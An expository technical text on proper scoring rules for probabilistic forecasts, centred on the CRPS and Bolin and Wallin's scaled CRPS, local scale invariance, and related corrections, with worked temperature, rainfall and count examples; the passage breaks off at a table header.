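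Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, used the CRPS formula for normal forecasts as the loss to train networks that correct two-day temperature forecasts at German weather stations. In 2016 the uncorrected ensemble had an average CRPS of 1.16 °C. A standard statistical correction with the same coefficients for all stations reduced it to 1.00 °C, and the best network reduced it to 0.78 °C. Correct normal forecasts that all had a standard deviation of 1.4 °C would also average about 0.78 °C.

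The CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error, so we can measure how much a statement of uncertainty adds. If the true distribution is normal with standard deviation σ, the best single number has an expected score of 0.80σ and the correct distribution has 0.56σ, which is 29% lower. Even a poor statement of uncertainty usually helps. A normal forecast with the right mean beats the single number in expectation as long as its standard deviation is less than 2√2 (about 2.8) times the true one.

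The single number can still score better than the distribution on a particular day. In the temperature example, this happens whenever the observation is within about 0.52 °C of 15 °C, which is about 21% of days. A few cases are therefore not enough to show that the distribution is the better forecast.

The CRPS is an integral of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast put all its probability on the value that occurred.

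### Forecasts without a density

The CRPS needs no special convention for point masses. Suppose a rainfall forecast gives a 60% probability to exactly zero and otherwise follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm. It scores 0.40 mm on a dry day and 6.94 mm on a day with 10 mm of rain. An ordinary exponential forecast with the same overall mean, 2 mm, scores 1.00 mm on the dry day. This is rightly a worse score, but the penalty is finite, whereas under the logarithmic score it would be infinite.

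The CRPS also gives forecasters little reason to put spikes of probability at the values a weather station can report. Gneiting and Raftery note that the problem of such spikes disappears for scores based on distribution functions. In the earlier example, the spikes move probability by at most 0.05 °C, and by about half that on average, so they can change the CRPS by no more than about 0.05 °C.

Random draws are enough to estimate the expectation form. Replacing the absolute difference with the distance between vectors gives the energy score, which extends this form to several quantities at once.

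## How the scaled CRPS is built and where it is defined

Under the CRPS, uncertain cases receive larger scores than predictable ones, even when every forecast is correct. An obvious way to reduce this difference is to divide each score by S(F, F), the expected score if the forecast is right. For the CRPS, this divisor is half the expected spread. An error of 3 °C would then receive a smaller penalty if the forecaster had stated high uncertainty.

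The forecaster chooses the divisor and can improve the expected score by reporting a wider forecast. In the running example, the true standard deviation is 2 °C and the forecaster has the right mean but reports a standard deviation s. The divided CRPS then has an expected value of √(2 + 8/s²) − 1, which keeps falling towards 0.41 as s grows. The squared error divided by the variance failed in the same way, and a similar remedy, adding the logarithm of the divisor, works here.

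| Reported standard deviation | CRPS ÷ S(F, F) | log S(F, F) | Sum | SCRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.16 | −0.57 | 1.59 | 1.64 |
| 2 °C (the truth) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.41 |
| 4 °C | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 1.54 |

The sum has its minimum at the truth, and so does the SCRPS, which is the same score up to a constant and a factor of two. Bolin and Wallin first circulated the idea in 2019, and *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* appeared in *Statistical Science* in 2023.

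### The general recipe

Bolin and Wallin show that the remedy works for any proper loss S with positive values, not just the CRPS. The standardised score is

S(F, y)/S(F, F) + log S(F, F).

The proof takes two steps. If y comes from G, the expected value of the new score is S(F, G)/S(F, F) + log S(F, F). Because S is proper, S(F, G) is at least S(G, G), so this expected value is at least

S(G, G)/S(F, F) + log S(F, F).

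With c = S(G, G) and x = S(F, F), the expression becomes c/x + log x, whose derivative is (x − c)/x². The expression decreases when x is below c and increases when x is above it, so its minimum is 1 + log c, at x = c. This is the expected score of G, so no forecast can have a better expected score than the true distribution. If S is strictly proper, the first step also rules out a tie.

The two terms have to carry equal weight. If we doubled the logarithm in the temperature example, the best standard deviation to report would be 1.2 °C, and if we halved it, 3.1 °C.

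Bolin and Wallin require S(F, y) to be positive for every forecast and observation, but the proof only requires S(F, F) and S(G, G) to be positive. The logarithmic score fails even this weaker condition. A normal forecast with a standard deviation below about 0.24 has a negative expected logarithmic score under itself, and dividing by a negative number would reverse the first inequality. The recipe is unnecessary for the logarithmic score, which already contains a term for the width of the forecast.

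### From the CRPS to the SCRPS

Write A for E|X − y|, the average distance from the forecast to the observation, and D for the expected spread, E|X − X′|. The CRPS is A − D/2, and S(F, F) is D/2. The recipe gives

(A − D/2)/(D/2) + log(D/2) = 2A/D + log D − 1 − log 2.

The constant −1 − log 2 does not affect rankings. If we drop it and halve the rest, we get the SCRPS:

SCRPS(F, y) = A/D + ½ log D.

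The first term measures the error in units of the forecast's spread, and the second penalizes a larger spread. For the forecast with mean 15 °C and standard deviation 2 °C, and an observation of 18 °C, A is 3.12 °C and D is 2.26 °C. The score is 1.38 + 0.41 = 1.79.

Bolin and Wallin point out that anyone who can compute the CRPS of a distribution, and the expected CRPS under that distribution, can also compute the SCRPS. Converting the data from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds ½ log 1.8, or 0.29, to every forecast's score, so the differences between scores don't change. The SCRPS can be negative, like the logarithmic score.

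Earlier, the logarithmic score ranked the 4 °C forecast above the 1 °C forecast, and the CRPS ranked them the other way round. The SCRPS agrees with the logarithmic score here. To see why, subtract the expected score of the truth, 1 + ½ log D for a correct forecast, from the expected score of F. With a little algebra, the divergence becomes

(CRPS divergence)/D + ½ (r − 1 − log r),

where r is the true expected spread divided by the forecast's. Neither term can be negative. The 1 °C forecast has the smaller CRPS divergence, 0.09 °C, but dividing by its small spread turns this into 0.08, and the second term adds 0.15 for getting the spread wrong by a factor of two. The 4 °C forecast has a CRPS divergence of 0.18 °C, which becomes only 0.04, and its second term is 0.10. The totals are 0.23 and 0.14. The second term treats the two forecasts differently because overstating the spread by some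 factor costs less than understating it by the same factor.

### The normal forecast

For a normal forecast, A is σ[2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1)] and D is 2σ/√π, with z, φ and Φ as in the CRPS formula. Substituting gives

SCRPS = (√π/2) [2φ(z) + z(2Φ(z) − 1)] + ½ log(2σ/√π).

The first part depends only on z and the second only on σ, as in the logarithmic score.

| z | Log score, σ = 1 | Log score, σ = 4 | CRPS, σ = 1 | CRPS, σ = 4 | SCRPS, σ = 1 | SCRPS, σ = 4 |
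|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 2.31 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 2.81 | 0.60 | 2.41 | 1.09 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.31 | 1.45 | 5.81 | 1.85 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 6.81 | 2.44 | 9.75 | 2.72 | 3.41 |

Increasing σ from 1 to 4 adds 0.69 to every SCRPS, half of what it adds to the logarithmic score. This additive pattern makes the SCRPS locally scale invariant, meaning that an error of a given size relative to the true spread receives the same penalty whatever that spread is. Down the columns, however, the SCRPS behaves more like the CRPS, rising linearly for large errors by about 0.89 per additional standard deviation.

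For a single observation with an error of 3 °C, the SCRPS is lowest at a reported standard deviation of about 3.35 °C. That lies between the 3 °C that minimises the logarithmic score and the 3.6 °C that minimises the CRPS.

### The wider family

A second construction by Bolin and Wallin places the CRPS and the SCRPS in one family, the generalised kernel scores. It starts from a measure of dissimilarity g(x, x′), such as the distance between x and x′, and a decreasing convex function h. Let A now stand for E g(X, y) and D for E g(X, X′). With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the score is

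−h(D) − 2h′(D)(A − D).

If the forecast is correct, A equals D on average, so the second term averages to zero and the expected score is −h(D). The choice of h therefore determines how much the expected score penalizes a correct forecast for its uncertainty.

| Dissimilarity | h(x) | Resulting loss | Expected loss if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | −x/2 | A − D/2, the CRPS | D/2 |
| Distance | −√x | A/√D | √D |
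| Distance | −½ log x | A/D + ½ log D − 1, the SCRPS minus 1 | ½ log D |
| Squared distance | −x/2 | (y − μ)² | σ² |
| Squared distance | −½ log x | z²/2 + log σ − 0.15 | log σ + 0.35 |

In the last two rows, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast, which need not be normal. Up to a constant, the last row is both half the Dawid–Sebastiani score and the logarithmic score of a normal forecast. So for normal forecasts, the logarithmic score and the SCRPS come from the same h and differ only in whether they square the distances. The later version of *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* notes that the first recipe also leads to the Dawid–Sebastiani score when applied to the squared error of the forecast mean.

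The score in the second row divides the average distance A by the square root of the expected spread D. It is strictly proper for forecasts with a finite mean and non-zero spread, whereas dividing by D itself is improper without a correction. In the temperature example, the expected value of A/√D is proportional to √(s + 4/s), which is smallest at s = 2. Bolin and Wallin suggest that this choice of h should behave much like the logarithmic one. However, the score still depends on scale, and it doubles if the forecast and the observation both become four times as spread out.

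Propriety for the whole family again takes two inequalities. Let M be the average dissimilarity between a draw from F and a draw from the true distribution G. Suitable measures of dissimilarity, which mathematicians call negative definite kernels, guarantee that M is at least the average of the two spreads, ½(D_F + D_G). For the ordinary distance, this just says that the CRPS divergence is not negative. Distances raised to any power above 0 and up to 2 qualify. Since −h′ is positive, the expected score of F is at least

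−h(D_F) − h′(D_F)(D_G − D_F).

This expression is minus the height at D_G of the tangent to h at D_F. Since h is convex, it never lies below its tangents, so the expression is at least −h(D_G), the expected score of the true distribution.

The first recipe is still useful outside this family. For example, Bolin and Wallin mention the continuous ranked logarithmic score, which replaces the Brier score at each threshold with a logarithmic score and has no kernel form.

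Anyone who implements these formulas from the literature should check them first. Waghmare and Ziegel derive the generalised kernel scores from the theory of entropies, but the last term of their printed formula lacks a factor of two. This omission changes only the constant in the SCRPS, but it reduces the CRPS to A, which is improper without the spread term. Bolin and Wallin's preprint puts the constant 1 on the wrong side of one equation, which is harmless. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) places it correctly.

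In Bolin and Wallin's original form of the SCRPS, −A/D − ½ log D, higher values are better. Pion and Vazquez (2025) print this form in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* but describe lower values as better. With this sign, a program that minimised the printed formula would reward forecasts for being far from the observation.

### Forecasts without a finite mean or without spread

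The SCRPS is defined only for forecasts with a finite mean and an expected spread greater than zero. For a Cauchy forecast, A and D are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined. The logarithmic score and the CRPS are still finite. If the observation falls at the centre of a standard Cauchy distribution, the logarithmic score is log π = 1.14 and the CRPS, computed from the distribution function, is 0.44.

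A point forecast has D = 0, so its SCRPS is undefined. Bolin and Wallin therefore count being able to compare probabilistic forecasts with deterministic models as an advantage of the CRPS.

The problem begins before the spread reaches zero. Shrinking any forecast towards the observation, so that every possible value X moves to y + t(X − y) with t between 0 and 1, multiplies both distances by t. The ratio A/D stays the same, so the SCRPS changes by ½ log t, which goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero. Each tenfold shrinkage lowers the loss by 1.15. The CRPS is multiplied by t, so it never falls below zero. The table shows what happens to normal forecasts centred on the observation or 0.05 °C away from it.

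| Standard deviation | CRPS, exact hit | Log score, exact hit | SCRPS, exact hit | SCRPS, miss by 0.05 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.23 °C | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 °C | 0.02 °C | −1.38 | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| 0.01 °C | 0.002 °C | −3.69 | −1.54 | 2.19 |
| 0.001 °C | 0.0002 °C | −5.99 | −2.69 | 40.92 |

If the forecast collapses onto any value other than the observation, A stays near the distance between the two while D goes to zero. The ratio then grows much faster than the logarithm falls, so the loss goes to plus infinity. When a continuous quantity is measured precisely, such a forecast is almost certain to miss, and the penalty deters forecasters from overstating their certainty. Exact hits become a real possibility when the data contain repeated values or when a flexible model can pass through its own training points.

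Suppose a rainfall forecast gives probability p to rain, with an exponentially distributed amount averaging 5 mm, and the remaining probability to exactly zero. At p = 40% this causes no difficulty, and a dry day scores 1.21 on the SCRPS. At p = 1% a dry day scores −0.65, and at p = 0.01% it scores −2.95. As p goes to zero, so does the spread, and the loss on a dry day falls without limit. The logarithmic score, extended to point masses, is −log(1 − p) on a dry day and never falls below zero. If 10 mm of rain falls when p = 0.01%, the forecast scores about 10,000 on the SCRPS and 12.8 on the logarithmic score. In a place where it never rained, the correct forecast would be a point mass at zero, which the SCRPS cannot score, and any forecast with some spread could be improved by narrowing it.

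Zero spread also arises by accident. If every simulation in a weather ensemble predicts no rain, the estimated spread is zero, even if a larger ensemble would have included a simulation with rain. Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function by giving a normal distribution at every input, have a similar problem. As Pion and Vazquez note, when a Gaussian process interpolates exact observations, its forecast at an observed input is a point mass at the known value. The SCRPS therefore has to be computed at new inputs, or at observed ones after removing their observations from the data.

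### Adding a constant to the spread

Bolin and Wallin suggest replacing h(x) = −½ log x with −½ log(x + γ), where γ is a positive constant. This function is still decreasing and convex, so the score remains proper. After adding 1 to match the SCRPS, it is

(A + γ)/(D + γ) + ½ log(D + γ).

The constant has to be added to the numerator as well as the denominator. Programmers often add a small number to the denominator alone to avoid division by zero, but the resulting score, A/(D + γ) + ½ log(D + γ), is not proper. With γ = 1 °C in the temperature example, its expected value is lowest when the reported standard deviation is about 1 °C, half the true value.

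For a point forecast, the corrected score is finite and equals 1 + ½ log γ plus the absolute error divided by γ. A point forecast that matches the observation exactly gets the lowest possible score, 1 + ½ log γ. When the spread is much larger than γ, the score is close to the SCRPS. When both A and D are much smaller than γ, it is close to the CRPS divided by γ, plus a constant. So γ sets the spread below which the score measures errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the spread.

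Bolin and Wallin let the user choose γ and leave the question of how best to choose it to future research. The choice can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose that nine days out of ten are dry and the tenth brings 1 mm of rain. One forecaster always says that it will certainly stay dry, and another always gives a 50% chance of 1 mm. With γ = 0.1 mm, their average scores are 0.85 and 0.74, so the second forecaster wins. With γ = 1 mm, they are 1.10 and 1.20, so the first wins, as under the CRPS. The precision of the measurements is a plausible starting point for γ, since differences in spread below it mean little, but no theorem shows that it is the best choice. Because γ has the units of the data, it must be converted along with them, or a change from millimetres to inches could reverse the ranking.

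## Ranking forecasts when cases differ in scale

Comparisons of forecasters usually average scores over cases that are not equally hard to predict. King (2023), in *Choosing the right forecast*, gives the example of stock returns, which vary far more in some periods than in others. Under the CRPS, the hard cases dominate such an average.

Suppose the true distributions in two cases are normal, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Correct forecasts have expected CRPS values of 0.056 and 0.564, so the second case contributes 91% of the total. These expected scores cancel when we compare forecasters, but the penalties for the forecasters' errors remain, and they also grow with the standard deviation.

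### What the same relative error costs

Suppose the true distribution for a case is normal with standard deviation σ. One forecaster reports the right mean but a standard deviation of (1 + t)σ. Another reports the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by dσ. For small t and d, we can calculate how much each error adds to the expected score.

For the logarithmic score, the part that depends on t is log(1 + t) + 1/(2(1 + t)²). For small t, the first term is approximately t − t²/2 and the second is approximately ½ − t + 3t²/2. Their sum is approximately ½ + t², so the error adds about t² to the score. The error in the mean adds exactly d²/2.

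The CRPS is the mean distance between a draw from the forecast and the observation, minus half the expected spread. With the wrong standard deviation, the difference between the draw and the observation is normal with mean zero and variance σ²(1 + (1 + t)²). Its mean size is

(2σ/√π) √(1 + t + t²/2) ≈ (2σ/√π)(1 + t/2 + t²/8).

Subtracting half the expected spread, (1 + t)σ/√π, from the mean distance leaves (σ/√π)(1 + t²/4), so the error in spread adds σt²/(4√π), or 0.141σt², to the expected CRPS. If the mean is wrong but the spread is correct, the mean distance is approximately (2σ/√π)(1 + d²/4), so the error adds σd²/(2√π), or 0.282σd².

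The SCRPS divergence from the previous section is the CRPS divergence divided by the forecast's expected spread, plus ½(r − 1 − log r), where r is the true spread divided by the forecast's. The expected spread is about 1.128σ. If only the mean is wrong, r is 1, so the second term is zero and the divergence is 0.282σd²/(1.128σ) = 0.25d². If only the standard deviation is wrong, the first term is 0.125t². Since r is then 1/(1 + t), r − 1 − log r is approximately t²/2, so the second term adds 0.25t², for a total of 0.375t².

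| Error | Log score | CRPS | SCRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation wrong by a fraction t | t² | 0.141σt² | 0.375t² |
| Mean wrong by d standard deviations | 0.5d² | 0.282σd² | 0.25d² |

Only the CRPS column contains σ. Overstating the standard deviation by 10% therefore worsens the CRPS ten times as much when σ is 1 as when it is 0.1, while it worsens each of the other two scores by the same amount in both cases.

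### Local scale invariance

*Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* turns this pattern into a definition. Let Z follow some fixed distribution, and let G(μ, σ) be the distribution of μ + σZ. Suppose the truth is G(μ, σ) and the forecast is G(μ + tσr₁, σ + tσr₂). The numbers r₁ and r₂ set the mix of location and scale error, and t sets its size relative to σ. As t shrinks to zero, the divergence behaves like

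s(μ, σ, r₁, r₂) tᵖ

for some power p. For smooth scores p is 2, because the expected score has its minimum at t = 0 and is therefore flat there. Bolin and Wallin call s the scale function, and they call a proper score locally scale invariant if s does not depend on μ or σ.

For normal distributions, the scale functions follow from the table:

- ½r₁² + r₂² for the logarithmic score,
- σ(0.282r₁² + 0.141r₂²) for the CRPS,
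- 0.25r₁² + 0.375r₂² for the SCRPS.

There is no term in r₁r₂ because the normal distribution is symmetric, so an error in the mean is penalized equally in either direction. Bolin and Wallin prove the general result for distributions with smooth densities and enough finite moments. The logarithmic score and the SCRPS are locally scale invariant. The scale function is proportional to σ for the CRPS and the absolute error, and to σ² for the squared error.

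Scale dependence can also give more weight to the more predictable cases. King notes that the Hyvärinen score, which is built from derivatives of the log density, is not locally scale invariant either. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, a mean that is off by d standard deviations adds a penalty of d²/(2σ²), so the most predictable cases dominate the average.

Bolin and Wallin require the penalty for an error to be the same at every scale. They reject requiring this of the whole score because such a score would have to ignore how concentrated a forecast is. The informed and uninformed forecasters from the earlier simulation would then receive equal scores.

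Bolin and Wallin illustrate the definition with the two standard deviations used above, 0.1 and 1. They computed the expected average score over the two cases, first varying the reported standard deviations and then the reported means. The average CRPS responded much more strongly to relative errors in the case with standard deviation 1, whereas the logarithmic score and the SCRPS responded equally to relative errors in either case.

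This can determine which forecaster ranks first. Suppose the true standard deviations are 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second, and two forecasters both report the correct means. Forecaster A reports standard deviations of 0.3 and 1, so the first is three times the true value. Forecaster B reports 0.1 and 1.5, so the second is 50% too large. The table gives each forecaster's average divergence from the truth.

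| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS | SCRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.3 and 1) | 0.327 | 0.0133 | 0.147 |
| B (0.1 and 1.5) | 0.064 | 0.0140 | 0.026 |

A is slightly better on the CRPS but worse by a factor of about five on the other two scores. If the two cases are equally important and the goal is relative accuracy, ranking A first by the CRPS is hard to defend.

### Changing units and transforming the data

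Changing units so that the data are multiplied by c adds log c to the logarithmic score, adds ½ log c to the SCRPS, and multiplies the CRPS by c. These changes don't affect the ranking of forecasts based on one variable.

When an average CRPS combines several variables, the choice of units can change which forecaster ranks first. Suppose forecaster A has a CRPS of 1.0 °C for temperature and 1.5 hPa for pressure, and forecaster B has 1.2 °C and 1.4 hPa. The plain averages are 1.25 for A and 1.30 for B, so A ranks first. With pressure in pascals, the averages are 75.5 and 70.6, so B ranks first. Under the logarithmic score or the SCRPS, a change of units adds the same constant to both forecasters' averages, so the difference between them stays the same.

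Rescaling the forecast and the truth together only adds a constant to the expected logarithmic score or SCRPS, and this constant cancels in the divergence. The penalty for a relative error is therefore independent of scale for large errors as well as small ones, whereas local scale invariance requires this only for small errors.

Differences in the logarithmic score do not change under any smooth invertible transformation of the outcome. If u = g(y), the forecast density for u is f(y)/|g′(y)|, so the score rises by log |g′(y)|. This term depends only on the observation and the transformation, so it cancels when we compare forecasts of the same case. For example, the difference in logarithmic score between two rainfall forecasts is the same whether we record rainfall in millimetres or take its logarithm.

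Unlike the logarithmic score, the CRPS and the SCRPS can rank forecasts differently after the variable is transformed. For a point forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error. If the observation is 100, a forecast of 40 has an error of 60 and ranks ahead of a forecast of 170, whose error is 70. After taking natural logarithms, the errors are 0.92 and 0.53, so the order reverses.

### Three applications

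Local scale invariance describes how a score weights errors. Bolin and Wallin used two simulations to study how often this weighting leads to a wrong choice, which the property alone does not show, and then examined the weights in a real dataset.

The first simulation used a stochastic volatility model, in which the standard deviation of the data changes randomly over time. The logarithm of the volatility, X, was 0.95 times its previous value plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.5. Each observation was normal with mean zero and standard deviation exp(X). In the long run, 95% of the volatilities lie between about 0.04 and 23. Bolin and Wallin simplified the task by letting the forecasts use the true value of X. They compared the correct model with two others that multiplied every standard deviation by 1 + Δ or 1 − Δ, with Δ between 0 and 0.5. Across 500 simulated series of length 600,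 they counted how often the correct model had the best average score. The logarithmic score and the SCRPS had almost identical success rates, and the CRPS did considerably worse.

A rough calculation shows why. At each time, the difference in CRPS between two of these models is the volatility multiplied by a random quantity that has the same distribution at all times. The average difference therefore weights the observations very unequally, and most of it comes from a few volatile periods. For a long series, this average is as informative as an equally weighted average of a fraction exp(−v) of the observations, where v is the variance of X. Here v is 2.56 and the fraction is about 8%, so 600 observations are as informative as about 46 from a series with constant volatility. For an individual series of this length, the equivalent number can be quite different from 46.

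The design favours scale-invariant scores because the wrong models make the same relative error at all times. All three scores are proper, so each would identify the correct model in a long enough series, but the CRPS needs more data to do so.

In the second simulation, the scale varied over space. Bolin and Wallin simulated a smooth Gaussian random field with variance 1 on a unit square and observed it at 100 or 200 random locations. Correlation became weak beyond a distance of about 0.1. They predicted the value at each location from all the others, so forecasts were narrow where neighbours were close and wide where the location was isolated. They compared the correct model with models that had the wrong value of the parameter controlling how quickly correlation falls with distance. They ran 2,000 simulations with 100 locations and 1,000 with 200. For a given error in the parameter, the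 logarithmic score and the SCRPS selected the correct model more often than the CRPS at both sample sizes. The CRPS gives most weight to isolated locations, where the data provide the least information about how nearby values are related.

The real dataset contained daily pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Bolin and Wallin modelled the counts with a negative binomial regression on ten variables, including the weekday and the numbers of nearby schools, shops and public transport stops. The variance in this model is μ + μ²/s, where μ is the expected count and s is a fitted constant, so on busy streets the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the expected count. The CRPS was high mostly on streets with large absolute errors, while the SCRPS was high mostly on streets with large errors relative to the predicted standard deviation. Leaving out the 20 or so streets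 (9%) with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS.

The average SCRPS was much less sensitive to leaving out streets, but this comparison is less informative than it looks because adding a constant to the SCRPS changes the percentage by which the average falls without changing any ranking. The application also involved only one model, so it shows how unequal the weights are but not whether they led to a wrong choice.

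### When large cases should count for more

The CRPS gives more weight to cases with larger scales, which is sometimes appropriate. If an electricity company pays the same price for each megawatt-hour it fails to predict, an error of 100 megawatt-hours costs it ten times as much as an error of 10, however uncertain each forecast was. Weighting relative errors equally would then direct effort towards cases where little money is at stake.

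Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. Suppose the number of cases in a county follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the population times a common rate. A locally scale invariant score gives an error of one standard deviation the same weight in every county, so each inhabitant of a small county counts for more than each inhabitant of a large one. This weighting would not suit a health ministry that wants to know the total number of patients.

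When the forecaster has the common rate wrong, the scale-invariant scores still weight the error by population, and the CRPS gives larger counties even more weight. If one county has 100 times the population of another, a rate that is 1% too high produces an error in the expected count that is 100 times as large. The error is only ten times as large in standard deviations, because the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean. By the formulas above, the resulting penalty is about 100 times as large in the larger county under the logarithmic score and the SCRPS, and about 1,000 times as large under the CRPS.

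We can also set the weights explicitly. A weighted average of proper scores remains proper if the weights are positive, fixed before the outcomes are known, and beyond the forecasters' influence. For instance, we could divide each street's CRPS by that street's average count in the previous year. This works well when past scale is a good guide to present uncertainty, but less well for something like stock returns, where volatility may change within days.

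### Other corrections for scale

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference method, such as a forecast based on long-term averages. With losses, a common form is

1 − (forecaster's average score)/(reference's average score).

A skill score is 0 for a forecaster who does as well as the reference and 1 for one with a score of zero. If we average the scores first and then divide by the reference's average, every forecaster has the same divisor, so the ranking doesn't change and the hard cases still dominate it. Dividing case by case gives less weight to cases where the reference does badly, which should include the hard ones, but the weights then depend on the outcomes.

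That makes the score improper, for a reason that covers many other corrections too. Multiply a proper score S by a positive weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. If the true distribution is G, the expected result is

E[w(Y)] × S(F, G_w),

where G_w is G with the probability of each outcome changed in proportion to its weight. The first factor does not depend on the forecast, and the second is lowest when F equals G_w. A forecaster who believes G therefore does best by reporting something else. With a skill score computed case by case, the weight is one over the reference's score, so it pays to exaggerate the probability of outcomes that the reference predicted well. Bolin and Wallin point out that skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper.

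Another remedy is to take logarithms of the forecasts and the observations before computing the CRPS. The result is still proper, because the transformation is fixed in advance and loses no information. Substituting u = log t in the integral shows what changes:

∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt/t.

Each threshold t now has a weight of 1/t, so differences between large values count for less. Suppose the median count is 100 pedestrians on one street and 10,000 on another, and the logarithm of the count is normal with standard deviation 0.3 on both. A correct forecast then has an expected score of 0.17 on either street.

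Taking logarithms equalises cases only if their relative uncertainty is the same. For Poisson counts that are not too small, the standard deviation of the logarithm is roughly one over the square root of the mean. This is about 0.32 for a mean of 10 and 0.03 for a mean of 1,000, so the smaller counts now dominate the average score. The method also fails for zeros and negative values. Adding 1 to every count before taking logarithms handles zeros, but the scores then depend on whether we count people or thousands of people.

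Expert judgment poses the problem in an extreme form, because experts may have to forecast quantities in unrelated units. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, studied 6,761 such forecasts by 526 experts and proposed a scale-invariant version of the CRPS. It replaces the observation with v = F(y), the probability that the expert gave to values no higher than y. It then computes the CRPS of a uniform forecast on the interval from 0 to 1 for the outcome v, which is

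v² − v + 1/3.

If the expert's distribution is right, v is uniformly distributed and the expected score is 1/6. The score ranges from 1/12, when the observation falls at the expert's median, to 1/3, when it falls at either end of the distribution.

This score has no units, but it does not measure how concentrated the forecast is, a problem Bolin and Wallin warned of with full scale invariance. In the temperature example, where the true standard deviation is 2 °C, an expert with the right mean has an expected score of 0.231 when reporting 1 °C, 0.167 when reporting 2 °C and 0.115 when reporting 4 °C, so the widest forecast does best. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the score does not penalise underconfidence, but argue that experts are much more often overconfident. The score also does not detect a consistent bias in location, since observations that always fall at the 40% quantile score the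 same as observations split between the 40% and 60% quantiles. Its advantage is that, if the expert is right, the distribution of the total score over several independent questions is known exactly. Nane and Cooke use it to test calibration and weight experts, not to replace the CRPS in ranking forecasts.

When forecasting extremes, we may need a score to treat different scales equally only for large events. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, by Helga Kristín Ólafsdóttir, Holger Rootzén and David Bolin, considers rainfall over a region where extremes are much larger in some places than in others. Drains and bridges are built for local conditions, so accuracy matters equally everywhere, but only for large events.

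It would be tempting to score only the days on which an extreme event occurred. This is another weight that depends on the outcome, and it rewards forecasters who exaggerate the risk. A weight inside the CRPS integral avoids the problem:

∫ w(t) (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

If w(t) is 1 above a chosen level and 0 below it, the score is proper and uses only thresholds above that level, but it still depends on scale. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues therefore rescale it in the same way that the SCRPS rescales the CRPS, measuring distances only above the level. They call the result the scaled weighted CRPS and its property local tail-scale invariance, meaning local scale invariance restricted to large events. They applied it to water levels in the Great Lakes, extreme rainfall in the northeastern United States and air pollution in the Piedmont region of Italy. Like the SCRPS, it has difficulty with zero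 spread, and a forecast that puts no probability above the chosen level has a weighted spread of zero.

### Two quantities called "scaled CRPS"

Papers on time-series forecasting often report a "scaled CRPS", written sCRPS, that is unrelated to Bolin and Wallin's score. It is the total CRPS divided by the total size of the observations:

Σ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ |yᵢ|.

This ratio is easy to tell apart from the SCRPS by its values. It is never negative, and because it has no units, converting the data from kilograms to tonnes does not change it. The SCRPS can be negative, and the same conversion shifts it by a constant.

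Within one dataset, every forecaster's score has the same divisor, so the ratio ranks forecasters exactly as the average CRPS does. Cases with large spread can still dominate the ranking. The ratio is meant to make results from different datasets easier to compare.

The ratio is not exactly proper either, because the divisor depends on the outcomes. Suppose a shop will sell either one or three units of a product tomorrow, each with probability ½, and we score only that day. The honest forecast, which gives 50% to each outcome, has an expected CRPS/|y| of 0.33. A forecast that gives 75% to one unit has 0.25, the lowest possible value, because the same CRPS counts three times as much when one unit is sold as when three are. With many observations, the divisor hardly depends on any one of them, so the incentive to distort the forecast is small.

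In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this ratio to test whether language models can spot poor sales forecasts from a plot. They computed it separately for each of 1,000 products over 28 days. The median was 0.34 for forecasts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged as unreasonable and 0.26 for the rest. However, the divisor differs between products, which complicates the comparison. If daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, a perfect forecast has a ratio of roughly 0.56/√λ, which is 0.28 for a product that sells four units a day and 0.06 for one that sells 100. Lower sales among the flagged products could therefore explain part of the gap. The ratio is also undefined for a product with no sales in the period.

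### A recent use of the SCRPS

In December 2025, Pion and Vazquez used Bolin and Wallin's SCRPS to compare a standard Gaussian process with versions whose predictive distributions they had recalibrated. Gaussian process forecasts are narrow near the exact observations and can be wide far from them, so an average CRPS would depend mostly on the sparsely covered parts of the input space. For each of six test functions, Pion and Vazquez averaged the SCRPS over 4,000 new inputs and 100 repetitions. The table shows the standard version and one recalibrated version, which kept the predicted means but changed the width and shape of the distributions around them.

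| Test function | Standard | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Ackley | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Hartmann | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| Dixon–Price | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| Rosenbrock | 6.82 | 6.81 |
| Branin | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The scores differ greatly between functions, mainly because the functions take values on very different scales. Only the differences within a row help compare the methods, and most are tiny. The exception is Branin, where the standard version's 90% intervals were much too wide, since they contained essentially all the true values. The improvement of 0.19 is about what a normal forecast with the right mean would gain if its standard deviation were 2.3 times too large and was then corrected.

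## Knowing which errors each score forgives

No forecaster knows the true distribution, so a score ranks forecasts that are all wrong. Suppose the true distribution is standard normal and two forecasts have the right mean, but one multiplies the standard deviation by k and the other divides it by k. The table gives each forecast's divergence.

| k | Log score, too wide | Log score, too narrow | CRPS, too wide | CRPS, too narrow | SCRPS, too wide | SCRPS, too narrow |
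|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
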